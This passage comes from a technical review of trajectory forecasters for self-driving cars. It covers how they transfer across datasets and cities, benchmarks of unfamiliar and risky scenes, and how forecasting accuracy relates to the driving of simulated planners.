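Without retraining, the ranking of the three forecasters changes. AutoBot has the lowest error in all four transfers to Waymo or Argoverse 2, but the highest in both transfers to nuScenes. Wayformer has a lower error than AutoBot when trained and tested on Waymo (2.10 against 2.47), but a higher one when the Waymo-trained models are tested on Argoverse 2 (3.60 against 3.23). A team that chose between them by Waymo scores and couldn't retrain would therefore pick the worse one for Argoverse 2's cities. Larger models may transfer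 less well because they fit the details of their training data more closely, but size can't be the whole explanation, since MTR is nearly four times the size of Wayformer and transfers about equally well.

A newer forecaster has not clearly solved this. *RetroMotion* (2025) trained a model of 24 million parameters on Waymo and tested it on Argoverse 2 with the UniTraj measures. The model's brier-minFDE was 3.51, better than MTR and Wayformer but worse than AutoBot. But its miss rate was much lower than AutoBot's, at 31% against 40%, so it must miss by larger distances when it does miss.

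### From one city to another

Even after the conversion, datasets can differ in the quality of their sensors and labelling. To exclude that, Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 10,000 samples from each of three cities in nuPlan, the dataset behind the driving simulator. The table gives its brier-minFDE:

| Trained in | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
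| Pittsburgh | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Boston | 4.1 | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| Singapore | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.1 |

The model trained in Singapore does worst on average, which Feng and colleagues attribute to driving on the left. That is probably only part of the reason, because the Boston model does worse in Pittsburgh, where traffic also keeps right, than in Singapore.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *STraj*, ran a similar test between Miami and Pittsburgh, using the older Argoverse 1 dataset and a three-second forecast. The table gives the best-of-six endpoint error for HPNet, a strong forecaster from 2024:

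| Training data | Tested in Pittsburgh | Tested in Miami |
|---|---|---|
| The city of the test | 1.22 m | 1.35 m |
| The other city only | 2.28 m | 3.89 m |
| The other city, plus self-training | 1.84 m | 2.25 m |

In self-training, the model forecasts motion in recordings from the new city without seeing how they continue. It keeps the forecasts that it gives a high probability and that hardly change between training rounds, and learns from them as if they were true. This recovered about 40% of the loss in Pittsburgh and 65% in Miami.

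Pittsburgh is a poor training city in this experiment, although it was the best of the three in nuPlan. Zhang and colleagues point out that the Miami scenes contain more road users and more lane segments, and vary more evenly in both. What a model learns from a city thus seems to depend as much on which streets the cars recorded as on the city itself.

### More data or more varied data?

Waymo's advantage comes from both the size and the variety of its data. It has 56 times as many tracks as nuScenes, but when Feng and colleagues trained AutoBot on 30,000 tracks from each dataset, the Waymo model still transferred best and the nuScenes model worst. The smaller sample did raise the Waymo model's error, from 3.23 to 4.04 on Argoverse 2 and from 3.73 to 4.42 on nuScenes.

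Waymo is more varied mainly because it has fewer easy cases. Between 54% and 68% of the tracks in each dataset are straight, but Waymo has about twice the share of left and right turns of the other two. Feng and colleagues also measured the error at the endpoint of a Kalman filter's forecast, which here extends the recent motion much as a constant-velocity forecast does. The error was within 10 m in 46% of the Argoverse 2 cases and 42% of the nuScenes cases, but only 24% of the Waymo cases. This fits the advantage that Demmler and colleagues found for varied data.

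Pooling the datasets improves forecasts most on the smallest one, nuScenes. Training on all three cut MTR's error there from 2.86 to 2.27 and put it first on the benchmark's leaderboard. MTR improved by 4% on Argoverse 2 and not at all on Waymo. AutoBot gained less from the extra data than the larger models did, and it did very slightly worse on Argoverse 2.

Pooling doesn't test transfer, though, because the pool includes training data from every test dataset. Training on two datasets and testing on the third would be fairer.

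The gains on nuScenes were also uneven. MTR's error fell from 4.85 to 2.82 on left turns and from 8.13 to 2.98 on right U-turns, but only from 2.58 to 2.31 on straight tracks. More examples of a rare manoeuvre evidently help a great deal. But the error barely changed (4.25 to 4.20) in the hardest group, where the Kalman filter is off by 50 to 100 m.

### Predicting which datasets will transfer

With enough datasets, researchers can test whether these losses were predictable. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* trained a network to compress the movements in a scene into 32 numbers, so that each dataset becomes a cloud of points. It then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how badly one cloud covers another. The result depends on direction. Waymo covers nuScenes fairly well (a score of 358), while nuScenes covers Waymo very poorly (36,602).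 The cross-dataset errors in *UniTraj* have the same asymmetry.

Across all pairs of datasets, higher scores went with larger errors when a smaller version of QCNet was trained on one dataset and tested on the other without retraining (rank correlation 0.81, where 1 means the two rankings are identical). Part of this correlation is expected, because five of the 24 datasets contain only pedestrians and errors in metres are larger where traffic is faster. Comparing average speeds alone gives a correlation of 0.62.

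By this measure, the two NGSIM freeways, I-80 and US-101, are similar to AD4CHE, a Chinese highway dataset, and highway datasets generally resemble each other more than they resemble urban ones. The measure therefore predicts poor transfer from NGSIM to city streets. The pairs also include forecasters trained on NGSIM or highD and tested unchanged on the roundabout datasets rounD and openDD, a test the roundabout studies lacked. But the correlation covers all pairs together, so it doesn't isolate the loss of accuracy from freeway to roundabout.

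In 20 pairs of datasets, further training on the new dataset tended to make the forecaster worse on its original one, and more so when the two were less alike. A company that adapts a highway forecaster to city streets would therefore have to test it on the highway again.

### Deleting road users who don't matter

A forecaster can also fail in a familiar city if the scene is unusual. Two earlier studies of Waymo scenes developed ways to test this.

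In *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues had people mark every road user who influenced how the recording car was driven. A road user counted as relevant if any of the five people viewing the scene marked them. On average, only 13% were relevant. The team then deleted the rest, such as cars in a distant car park, and used several forecasters to predict the recording car's path again. The deleted road users hadn't affected the car's actual path, so a good forecaster should have given nearly the same forecast as before.

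Average minADE rose by 2% to 8%, but larger changes in individual scenes partly cancelled out. The forecast from MultiPath++, one of the models tested, improved in 43% of scenes. The typical absolute change per scene was 0.07 to 0.23 m, or 25% to 38% of the original error, and in a few scenes it was as much as 8 m. In one example, a model no longer predicted the right turn that the car went on to make.

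Roelofs and colleagues suggest that models partly use other vehicles to work out where the road is, even though they have a map, because some forecasts no longer followed the road layout when those vehicles were removed. Training on more data made the models less sensitive to these removals, as did randomly removing parked vehicles during training.

### Withholding the risky scenes

In *SafeShift*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2023) looked for risky scenes in recordings that contain almost no crashes. They scored each scene on quantities such as speed, time to collision and the braking needed to avoid one. They then rescored the scene as if a road user had continued along the lane at constant speed, like a distracted driver, and kept the higher score. A scene in which a driver brakes in good time for a cyclist can therefore count as risky.

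Researchers trained two forecasters on the 80% of about 170,000 scenes with the lowest risk scores and tested them on the rest. MTR's best-of-six final error was 1.59 m on both groups, but its collision rate, which measures how often a forecast path ran into the recorded path of another road user, rose from 0.044 on the lower-risk scenes to 0.100 on the riskier ones.

### ControlledShifts: three ways to make a test unfamiliar

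The newest benchmark brings these ideas together. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, took about 45,000 Waymo scenes and split them in four ways. In each, the models train on 70% of the scenes and are checked on another 15% of the same kind. The last 15% is the test:

- In the random split, the test scenes are a random sample.
- In the background split, they are the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, as marked for *Causal Agents*, and the irrelevant ones are then deleted.
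- In the safety split, they are the scenes with the highest risk scores, calculated as in *SafeShift* but from the recording car's point of view.
- In the road-layout split, they are scenes whose maps form the most distinct groups. A program turns each map into a network of connected lanes, summarises its shape in numbers and sorts the maps into ten groups.

The last three splits share few test scenes, so they are largely separate tests. They all measure how much forecasts worsen in unfamiliar scenes, not whether a car could detect such scenes while driving.

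The benchmark compares AutoBot, SceneTransformer, Wayformer and a reduced MTR with a naive model, a small network that receives only the vehicle's own track, without a map or neighbours. The table shows how much worse each model did on the test scenes than on familiar ones:

| Change in minFDE | Random | Background | Safety | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
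| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Mean of the five | +0.6% | +21.1% | +10.9% | +13.0% |
| Mean change in collision rate | −0.2% | −21.9% | +25.6% | −5.4% |

In the random split, the mean error changes by less than 1%. Like the usual NGSIM split, it gives little evidence of how well a model performs in unfamiliar scenes.

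Deleting neighbours in the background split can't affect the naive model, because it never receives them. Its error still rises by 12.3%, so a good part of the mean increase of 21.1% probably comes from the crowded scenes themselves and not from the deletions. The fall in collision rate means little because most of the other road users are gone.

In the safety split, the naive model does only 3% worse, while the others do 8% to 21% worse. The mean collision rate rises by more than twice as much as the mean error. Collisions also rose more than error in *SafeShift*, though there MTR's error didn't rise at all. Navarro and colleagues trained on far fewer scenes, which may explain the difference. If so, more data can bring the distance error back down without removing the extra collisions.

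Risky scenes may be harder even for a model trained on many of them. *LongComp* (2025) separates difficulty from unfamiliarity by sorting Waymo road users by what they were doing and what was around them. In its first test set, the behaviour and the surroundings had each appeared in training, but never together. In the second, at least one of them was entirely new. Both sets were about 20% harder than the familiar scenes, as measured by the Kalman filter's error. MTR's minFDE rose by 7.8% on the first set and 19.0% on the second. Since the two sets were about equally hard, most of the difference is probably due to unfamiliarity.

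### Simple roads can be unfamiliar too

The withheld scenes in the road-layout split are simpler than the training scenes. Most show long, straight, fast roads with few crossings, while the training scenes include dense junctions and car parks. The naive model's error falls by 4.6% on the withheld scenes, so they are slightly easier to forecast from a vehicle's own motion, but all four models that use the map and the neighbours perform worse on them.

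Transfer can therefore fail from complicated city streets to highway-like roads as well as in the other direction. The loss is moderate for the stronger models, with error rising by about 8% for Wayformer and MTR. AutoBot's error rises by 36.6%, which accounts for much of the 13.0% mean increase. The fast roads in this test come from Waymo's urban and suburban recordings, and real freeways might differ more.

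Differences of a few percentage points may not mean much, because Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per split. The naive model's error on familiar scenes is 10.6 m in the random split but 8.0 m in the road-layout split. Leaving out the straight roads can't explain the drop, since the model's error on those roads is only 7.7 m. The training runs must have turned out quite differently. Comparing familiar with withheld scenes is safer, because both scores come from the same trained model.

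### Lower error, more collisions

Wayformer has the lowest minFDE of the five models on all four test sets. In the random split, its error on familiar scenes is 2.3 m, compared with 10.6 m for the naive model, but its collision rate is higher (0.060 versus 0.048). SceneTransformer and MTR also have higher collision rates than the naive model in that split.

The collision rate is the share of scenes in which a forecast path comes within 0.25 m of the path that another road user actually took. It is not a crash rate, for several reasons:

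- It is an open-loop measure, and a planner might never have used the path that "collided".
- Even a perfect forecast can score above zero. In *SafeShift*, which counts collisions slightly differently, the recorded tracks themselves had a rate of 0.005 in ordinary scenes and 0.017 in risky ones, although real crashes are extremely rare in the data.
- The 0.25 m threshold is very tight if it applies to the centres of vehicles, as the definition suggests. Two cars side by side touch when their centres are still nearly 2 m apart, so many forecasts that would mean contact don't count.

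A very inaccurate model can also have a low collision rate by accident. If it places a car in an empty field, the forecast is useless but contains no collision. A more accurate model keeps the car in its lane, where a small error in speed can make it overlap the vehicle ahead. This may be why the naive model does better than Wayformer, and it means that a lower collision rate alone doesn't show that a forecaster is safer. The rate is more useful for comparing models with similar errors, or one model on two sets of scenes. Even then, some of the increase in risky scenes comes from people being closer together. In *SafeShift*, the rate for the recorded tracks rises by 0.012, about a fifth of MTR's increase of 0.056.

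The overall scores that Navarro and colleagues propose can hide a forecaster's poor result on one measure. To score quality, they divide the naive model's result on each of five measures by the forecaster's, so that a ratio above 1 is an improvement, and then average the ratios. In the random split, Wayformer's ratio is about 4.6 for minFDE and 0.8 for collision rate. Its overall score is still 3.0 because large reductions in distance error outweigh the worse collision rate.

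AutoBot seems to be the exception, with both a low minFDE (2.5 m) and by far the lowest collision rate (0.017). This is weak evidence that a forecaster can do well on both measures, because the model may have been set up or scored incorrectly. Its minADE is also about 2.5 m, and in the safety split it is higher than its minFDE, whereas for the other models minADE is a little over a third of minFDE. AutoBot's brier-minFDE is also always 0.69 above its minFDE, which is the penalty for giving all six forecasts the same probability, $(1-\tfrac16)^2\approx0.69$.

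Stoler and colleagues tried to reduce collisions directly by giving risky situations more weight in training and rewarding models for assigning high probability to forecasts that avoid other road users. Both collisions and error fell for a simpler recurrent model. For MTR, the collision rate in risky scenes fell from 0.100 to 0.086, but the final error rose from 1.59 to 1.91 m. A team choosing between the two versions of MTR by minFDE would keep the one with more collisions.

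## Forecasters tested inside two planners

No planner acted on the forecasts in the tests on Waymo scenes, so a forecast path that ran into another road user had no effect on driving. In May 2025, Bouzidi and colleagues connected three of the forecasters from those tests (MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot) to planners in the nuPlan simulator and had a simulated car drive using their forecasts.

### Eight forecasters in fifty scenes

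The team tested each forecaster at its normal size and in a smaller version. Shrinking reduced MTR from 65.2 to 9.3 million parameters (86% fewer), Wayformer from 15.2 to 3.9 million and AutoBot from 1.5 to 0.74 million. The team trained all six models on nuScenes, Argoverse 2, Waymo and Shifts, but not on nuPlan. Each model takes one second of motion as input and forecasts the next six seconds.

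Two other forecasters were included for comparison. The kinematic forecaster uses only a road user's present motion. One version assumes constant velocity, and a six-mode version adds slight turns, acceleration and braking. The oracle uses the road user's true future motion from the recording.

Most nuPlan scenes involve little interaction, so the team searched for close encounters. They looked for places where the car's path crosses or merges with someone else's, and calculated how far apart in time the two would arrive:

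$$\Delta=\min_t\,\lvert \tau_{\text{car}}(t)-\tau_{\text{other}}(t)\rvert ,$$

where $\tau(t)$ is the time each would still need to reach the meeting point at its speed at time $t$. In the invented shared-space encounter, the car and the pedestrian would both arrive after three seconds, so $\Delta$ is zero. The team chose 50 scenes with a $\Delta$ of at most three seconds, including merges, lane changes, intersections and pedestrian crossings. Each lasts 15 seconds. All other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does.

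### Planning for the most probable forecast

The first planner, model predictive contouring control (MPCC), uses one forecast per road user:

1. It takes the most probable mode for each road user and discards the others.
2. It searches for the steering and acceleration that give the lowest cost over the next few seconds without hitting any of the forecast positions.
3. The car carries out the first tenth of a second of this plan, and the planner starts again with new forecasts.

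The cost at step $k$ is

$$J_k=\begin{bmatrix}e^c_k\\ e^l_k\end{bmatrix}^{\top}Q\begin{bmatrix}e^c_k\\ e^l_k\end{bmatrix}-q_v v_k+u_k^{\top}R\,u_k .$$

Here $e^c_k$ is the car's sideways distance from its route, $e^l_k$ is the error in the planner's estimate of the car's progress along the route, and $v_k$ is the car's speed along the route. The vector $u_k$ contains the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) and the rate of steering. The weights $Q$, $q_v$ and $R$ balance staying on the route, making progress and driving smoothly. A further penalty grows as the car approaches a forecast position.

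In the earlier example with the parked van, MPCC would rely on the forecast that the cyclist stops, and would change its plan only when another mode became the most probable.

### Keeping a plan for each possibility

The second planner prepares for several futures at once. Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*, describe how it works:

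1. For each mode, it calculates where the car could be at every moment, given its limits on speed and acceleration, without hitting the forecast road user. This gives a driving corridor.
2. It compares the corridors. If two overlap enough throughout the planning period, it merges them and keeps only the part they share, so a plan inside the merged corridor is safe under both modes. It also adds their probabilities together.
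3. It gives each remaining corridor its own branch, with a complete plan for that future.
4. It requires all the plans to be identical up to a branching time, after which they can differ.
5. The car carries out the start of the shared part, and the planner repeats the process with new forecasts.

With $\pi_s$ as the probability of branch $s$ and $k_b$ as the branching time, the planner solves

$$\min\sum_{s}\pi_s\sum_{k}J_k(z_{k,s},u_{k,s})\quad\text{subject to}\quad u_{k,i}=u_{k,j}\ \text{ for all branches } i,j \text{ and } k\le k_b ,$$

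where $z_{k,s}$ is the car's state. A branch with a low probability counts for little in the total cost, but its plan still has to avoid a collision. The 5% chance that the cyclist swings out therefore can't simply disappear, as it does in MPCC.

The branching time matters because waiting gives the planner better information, but waiting too long can rule out a good manoeuvre. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the car is driving at 10 m/s and is 25 m from the place where the cyclist might enter its path. Braking at 4 m/s², it needs 12.5 m to stop. It can therefore keep its speed for another 12.5 m, or 1.25 seconds, and still have both options. In that time the forecaster produces twelve new forecasts, and the cyclist may make her intention clear.

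This method has two limitations that both apply in a busy shared space. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that most contingency planners don't consider who might be hidden from view, and that running them in real time is still difficult in dense traffic that the car can only partly see.

### The choice of planner made the larger difference

The table lists each forecaster's best-of-six average error in the simulated scenes, the share of scenes with an at-fault collision, and the nuPlan score. The kinematic forecaster has two errors listed, the first for constant velocity and the second for the six-mode version.

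| Forecaster | minADE in simulation | Collisions, single-mode planner | Score | Collisions, contingency planner | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| MTR | 0.94 m | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.98 m | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Wayformer | 0.87 m | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.88 m | 10% | 0.693 | 4% | 0.836 |
| AutoBot | 1.07 m | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
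| AutoBot-Mini | 1.18 m | 14% | 0.580 | 4% | 0.805 |
| Kinematic | 2.93 / 1.52 m | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

With all eight forecasters, the car had fewer collisions and a higher score under the contingency planner. In 400 runs per planner, it had 55 collisions under the single-mode planner and 19 under the contingency planner. The car also drove more slowly under the contingency planner, averaging 7.9 to 8.6 m/s compared with 8.9 to 9.6 m/s, and its rides were slightly jerkier.

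Bouzidi and colleagues credit the improvement to the contingency planner's use of several modes, but much of it may come from other features of the planner, such as its driving corridors and its lower speed. With the oracle, which forecasts only one future, the planner had no second future to plan for, yet collisions still fell from 12% to 2%. They fell by a similar amount with the six learned forecasters, from 13% to 5% on average.

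The single-mode planner still caused collisions in six scenes (12%) when the oracle gave it everyone's exact future movements. This also limits what better forecasting can achieve with that planner.

### What fifty scenes can and can't settle

MTR-Mini beat the full-size MTR with the contingency planner, by 0.850 to 0.818, although its forecasts were slightly less accurate. The difference between collision rates of 2% and 8% could be due to chance, since those rates represent one scene and four. If five collisions were divided at random between two equally safe forecasters, a split of four to one or worse would occur three times in eight.

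These few collisions also account for MTR-Mini's higher score. A scene with an at-fault collision normally scores zero, so dividing each model's average score by its share of scenes without a collision gives a rough average for those scenes. This is 0.89 for MTR and 0.87 for MTR-Mini, so MTR-Mini's whole lead comes from three scenes.

By the same calculation, the seven forecasters other than the oracle rank in nearly the same order as they do by accuracy in the simulation. Wayformer and MTR score 0.89, their smaller versions 0.87, AutoBot 0.86, AutoBot-Mini 0.84 and the kinematic forecaster 0.78. The comparison slightly favours forecasters with more collisions, because it drops the scenes that were hardest for them. Even so, it suggests that more accurate forecasts helped the contingency planner drive well. There were too few collisions to rank the forecasters by safety.

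The kinematic forecaster shows most clearly that accuracy matters up to a point. With the contingency planner, it had the lowest score, the lowest speed and the most jerk, but it collided in only two scenes, half as many as MTR. Its poor forecasts seem to have reduced progress and comfort more than safety. When the team grouped all the runs by forecasting error, driving quality with the contingency planner stayed about the same until the average error exceeded roughly 1.3 m. All six learned forecasters averaged less than that, which may be why the differences between them mattered so little.

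With the single-mode planner, the kinematic forecaster matched the best learned forecaster's score of 0.697, although it had the most collisions (18%). Its average of about 0.85 in the other scenes made up for them. A single score can therefore obscure worse safety when smoothness and progress are better.

### Larger errors in the scenes that matter

The forecasters were less accurate in the 50 simulated scenes than their benchmark results suggest. MTR's minADE was 0.60 m on held-out scenes from its training datasets and 0.64 m on nuPlan's recordings, so training on several datasets had evidently prepared it well for new cities. But in the simulated scenes its error rose to 0.94 m, and Wayformer's rose from 0.50 to 0.87 m.

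Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to harder scenes. But the kinematic forecaster's errors didn't rise, which complicates that explanation. Its six-mode version had an error of 1.85 m on the nuPlan recordings and 1.52 m in the simulation. The recorded test set leaves out trivial cases, while the simulation includes every forecast, so the simulated cases were probably easier to extrapolate.

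The replayed traffic may cause part of the learned models' trouble. If the simulated car arrives later than the human driver did, a replayed car may still brake for the spot where the human driver had been. A forecaster that has learned how drivers respond to each other would have no basis for predicting that braking. The simulation itself can therefore cause distribution shift, and the 0.94 m may overstate how much worse MTR would be in similar encounters on a real street.

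### When forecasts flicker

Benchmarks ask for one forecast per road user and scene, but a car receives a new one every tenth of a second. Temporal consistency describes how well successive forecasts agree. Bouzidi and colleagues measure it as

$$TC=\frac{\lVert \hat x_{t|N}-\hat x_{t+1|N-1}\rVert}{v_t},$$

where $\hat x_{t|N}$ is the position forecast at step $t$ for $N$ steps later, and $v_t$ is the road user's speed. Both forecasts refer to the same future moment, so a perfectly steady forecaster scores zero. Dividing by speed makes the result large for anyone who is barely moving.

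Suppose a forecaster gives nearly equal probabilities to the cyclist's two main options, stopping and swinging out. Small changes in her measured position can then change which option ranks first at every step. Each time, the single-mode planner receives a completely different forecast, so it alternates between planning to pass and planning to brake, and may fail to find a good plan. The contingency planner keeps a branch for each option, so a change in ranking alters only the branches' weights.

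This would explain why AutoBot scored badly with the single-mode planner. Its temporal consistency was 5.46 and AutoBot-Mini's was 6.13, compared with 2.61 to 3.18 for MTR, Wayformer and their smaller versions (lower is steadier). The kinematic forecaster, at about 1, was the steadiest after the oracle. But the evidence for a general effect comes largely from the two AutoBot versions, which also had the worst negative log-likelihood. Average jerk with these two (0.21 and 0.24 m/s³) was hardly higher than the 0.20 with MTR, so their unsteady forecasts had little visible effect on average smoothness.

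A steady forecast isn't always good either. The forecast should change when the cyclist starts to swing out, but the formula counts that change as an inconsistency. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) makes a more useful distinction, based on which way two road users will pass around each other. It allows one change in the predicted outcome as a correction, but counts a switch to another outcome and back as inconsistent.

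A forecast's stated uncertainty can affect a planner as much as the position it predicts. Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, using a planner that keeps the car out of the area where each road user is likely to be. If the stated uncertainty is too high, these areas become too large and the car swerves or brakes unnecessarily, and if it is too low, the car passes too close to other road users.

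Shah and colleagues compared Trajectron++ with HAICU, a version that also accounts for the car's uncertainty about each road user's type. On eight-second forecasts in nuPlan, Trajectron++ had the lower error (a minADE of 4.71 m against 5.70 m), yet the car scored 0.55 with Trajectron++, 0.72 with constant-velocity forecasts and 0.79 with HAICU. They attribute HAICU's advantage to better calibration, meaning that its stated uncertainty matched its actual errors more closely.

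### The 2023 study with traffic that reacts

In the 2025 tests, other road users didn't react to the car. Tran and colleagues had already tested forecasters in traffic that reacts, using SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real street layouts with dense crowds of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians. They trained all their forecasters on simulator data, then ran eight of them in 50 scenarios each. The eight ranged from a constant-velocity model to HiVT, a transformer that uses a map.

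The tests used two planners. RVO plans a short time ahead and chooses a velocity that avoids the forecast positions. DESPOT simulates many possible futures, including how others might respond to the car, and searches for the action that works best across them. Driving performance was the average of three scores, for safety, speed and smoothness. The safety score counted any approach within 1 m as a collision, because DESPOT hardly ever caused a real one.

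The study's main result was that error measured during the drive predicted driving performance while error on recorded data didn't, but the correlations differed between the two planners. A correlation of −1 would mean that lower error always went with better driving. With RVO, the correlation was 0.00 for error on recorded data and −0.77 for error measured during the drive. With DESPOT, the correlations were 0.65 and −0.51. Measuring error during the drive therefore moved the correlation 77.0% of the way to −1 with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. Tran and colleagues attribute these percentages to the dynamics gap, the difference between recorded traffic and traffic that responds to the car.

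The figures imply correlations of about −0.77 for RVO and −0.51 for DESPOT. With only eight forecasters, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 in size before chance is unlikely to explain it, so the DESPOT result is merely suggestive. With RVO, scoring the best of several forecasts on recorded data (minADE) closed 70% of the gap, making it nearly as informative for that planner as error measured during the drive.

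The dynamics gap can't explain the 2025 results in the same way, because the other road users in that study followed the same paths whichever forecaster the car used. The two studies' results also differ on temporal consistency, which correlated only weakly with driving performance in SUMMIT. The planners may be the reason, since RVO plans only a short way ahead, where forecasts change less, and DESPOT considers many futures at once.

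SUMMIT also revealed the cost of slow forecasts. DESPOT had to stop and act after a fixed time, so a slow forecaster left it with less time to search. The table gives driving performance in real time, and with ten and thirty times as long to plan:

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
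| Constant acceleration | 1 ms | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

When the planner had to run in real time, the two simplest formulas performed best by a wide margin. When it had thirty times as long, the LSTM did slightly better than constant velocity, but HiVT still did not. The study used graphics cards released in 2018, and faster hardware would narrow these gaps. The 2025 planners needed only one set of forecasts per step, so even MTR, which took 60 milliseconds, finished within the 100 milliseconds available, though a car's own computer might be slower than the server used in the tests.

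### Evidence that lower error does help

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues trained 84 forecasters of the same design, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving. They then briefly trained the models further to drive a simulated car along a route. Some of the other road users were replayed from recordings, and others reacted to the simulated car.

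Forecasting error and the number of failed scenes both fell as the computing power used for the original training increased. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies, including the 2025 tests in nuPlan, found no such link because they compared models with different designs, sizes and training goals.

That explanation is reasonable for MTR and AutoBot. It works less well for MTR and MTR-Mini, which have the same basic design and training data, although 50 scenes are too few to contradict Waymo's trend. The two experiments also tested different tasks, because Waymo's model chose the car's path, while MTR forecast other people's movements for a separate planner.

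Waymo's definition of failure also makes the two kinds of test more alike. A scene counted as failed if the car collided or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver. A model that imitates recorded driving more accurately should do better on the progress conditions almost by definition. The combined count doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions.

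### Scoring a path by its consequences

Simulated driving is slow and expensive to test, so a good open-loop measure would still be valuable. One option is to check what a proposed path would lead to, instead of how far it lies from the recorded one. NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark for planners, does this by running a four-second path against replayed traffic. Its score is

$$\text{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,TTC+2\,C+5\,EP}{12},$$

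where $NC$ stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, May 2026) compared planners' published NAVSIM scores with their results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes with reacting traffic. The rank correlation between the two was 0.90 across eight planners. The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance from the recorded path and Bench2Drive results across seven planners, where −1 would mean that planners closer to the path always ranked higher. Recalculating from the seven pairs of results in the paper gives −0.14, but neither value is distinguishable from zero.

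Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83 with closed-loop driving, compared with 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, a range too narrow to distinguish them well, so the lower correlation doesn't mean that safety matters less. Bench2Drive also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive, the most cautious of the eight, ranked third on NAVSIM but fifth in closed loop.

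The eight planners also differed in their sensors and training data, and one planner's Bench2Drive score can vary by about five points between runs. More importantly for forecasting, both benchmarks score the path a planner chooses for its own car. Researchers could test forecasters in a similar way by giving more weight to errors that would change the car's plan. *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) describes several such measures, but the high correlation for planners doesn't show that these measures would work equally well for forecasts of other road users.

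### Training forecasters on their own mistakes

Closed-loop driving can also be part of training. A model that learns only from recordings always starts from a position that a human driver reached. When a car follows the model's output, each small error moves it somewhere slightly different, and the next forecast starts from there. Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026), in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, train a model to recover from such errors:

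1. The model forecasts the car's own path for six seconds from a recorded position.
2. The simulated car follows the forecast for two seconds and ends up slightly off the recorded path.
3. The model forecasts the remaining four seconds from this new position, and training pushes it back towards the recorded path.
4. The process repeats until the six seconds are over.

Each mode learns only from positions it led to. The team also keeps the training signal of later forecasts from changing earlier ones. Without this rule, the model seemed to learn to steer into positions easy to forecast from, and it did best only when it updated its forecasts at the same rate as in training.

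With new forecasts every half second, the share of paths that ended in a collision fell on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Trained on recordings only | With closed-loop training |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% |
| DeepScenario (drone recordings of busy intersections) | 4.46% | 2.92% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% |

When the car followed a single six-second forecast to the end, closed-loop training made little difference. On nuScenes, for instance, the collision rates were 2.97% and 2.96%. An ordinary open-loop test would therefore have shown almost none of the benefit.

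The gain can be much larger at a busy site. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) reduced collisions from 10.13% to 2.08% at one Frankfurt intersection, with new forecasts every second. They describe the surrounding traffic in their training as reactive, but Yadav and colleagues found that simulated neighbours mostly reproduced their recorded paths when given their true destinations. The model probably improved by learning to correct drift and learned little about negotiating with others.

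In both papers, a model forecasts the self-driving car's own path, and the tests use replayed traffic. Neither paper shows whether similar training would improve forecasts of pedestrians who slow down or keep walking depending on what the car does.

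## Planners moved to unfamiliar cities with many pedestrians

The 2025 nuPlan tests changed the forecaster but used the same cities. In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead tested planners at five sites outside nuPlan's four cities, including a crowded part of central Munich. They used five trained planners, each with its own way of forecasting, and did not retrain them for the new sites.

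### From drone footage to simulated drives

The scenes come from 15 hours of drone footage that Dhaouadi, Meier and colleagues (2025) published with *Highly Accurate and Diverse Traffic Data*. About 140,000 of its 177,000 tracks belong to pedestrians and only 13,000 to cars. Each city contributes one site:

| City | Site | Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Sindelfingen | Parking area | 490 |
| Stuttgart | T-junction without traffic lights | 206 |
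| Munich | Crowded inner-city area | 205 |
| San Francisco | Steep junction without traffic lights | 180 |
| Berlin | Main road with a 50 km/h limit | 101 |

Canevaro and colleagues turned this footage into 1,182 nuPlan scenes:

1. They converted the map of each site, including lanes, junctions and speed limits, to nuPlan's format.
2. They cut the recordings into 18-second windows, each overlapping the next by six seconds. The first three seconds serve as history and the planner drives for the other 15.
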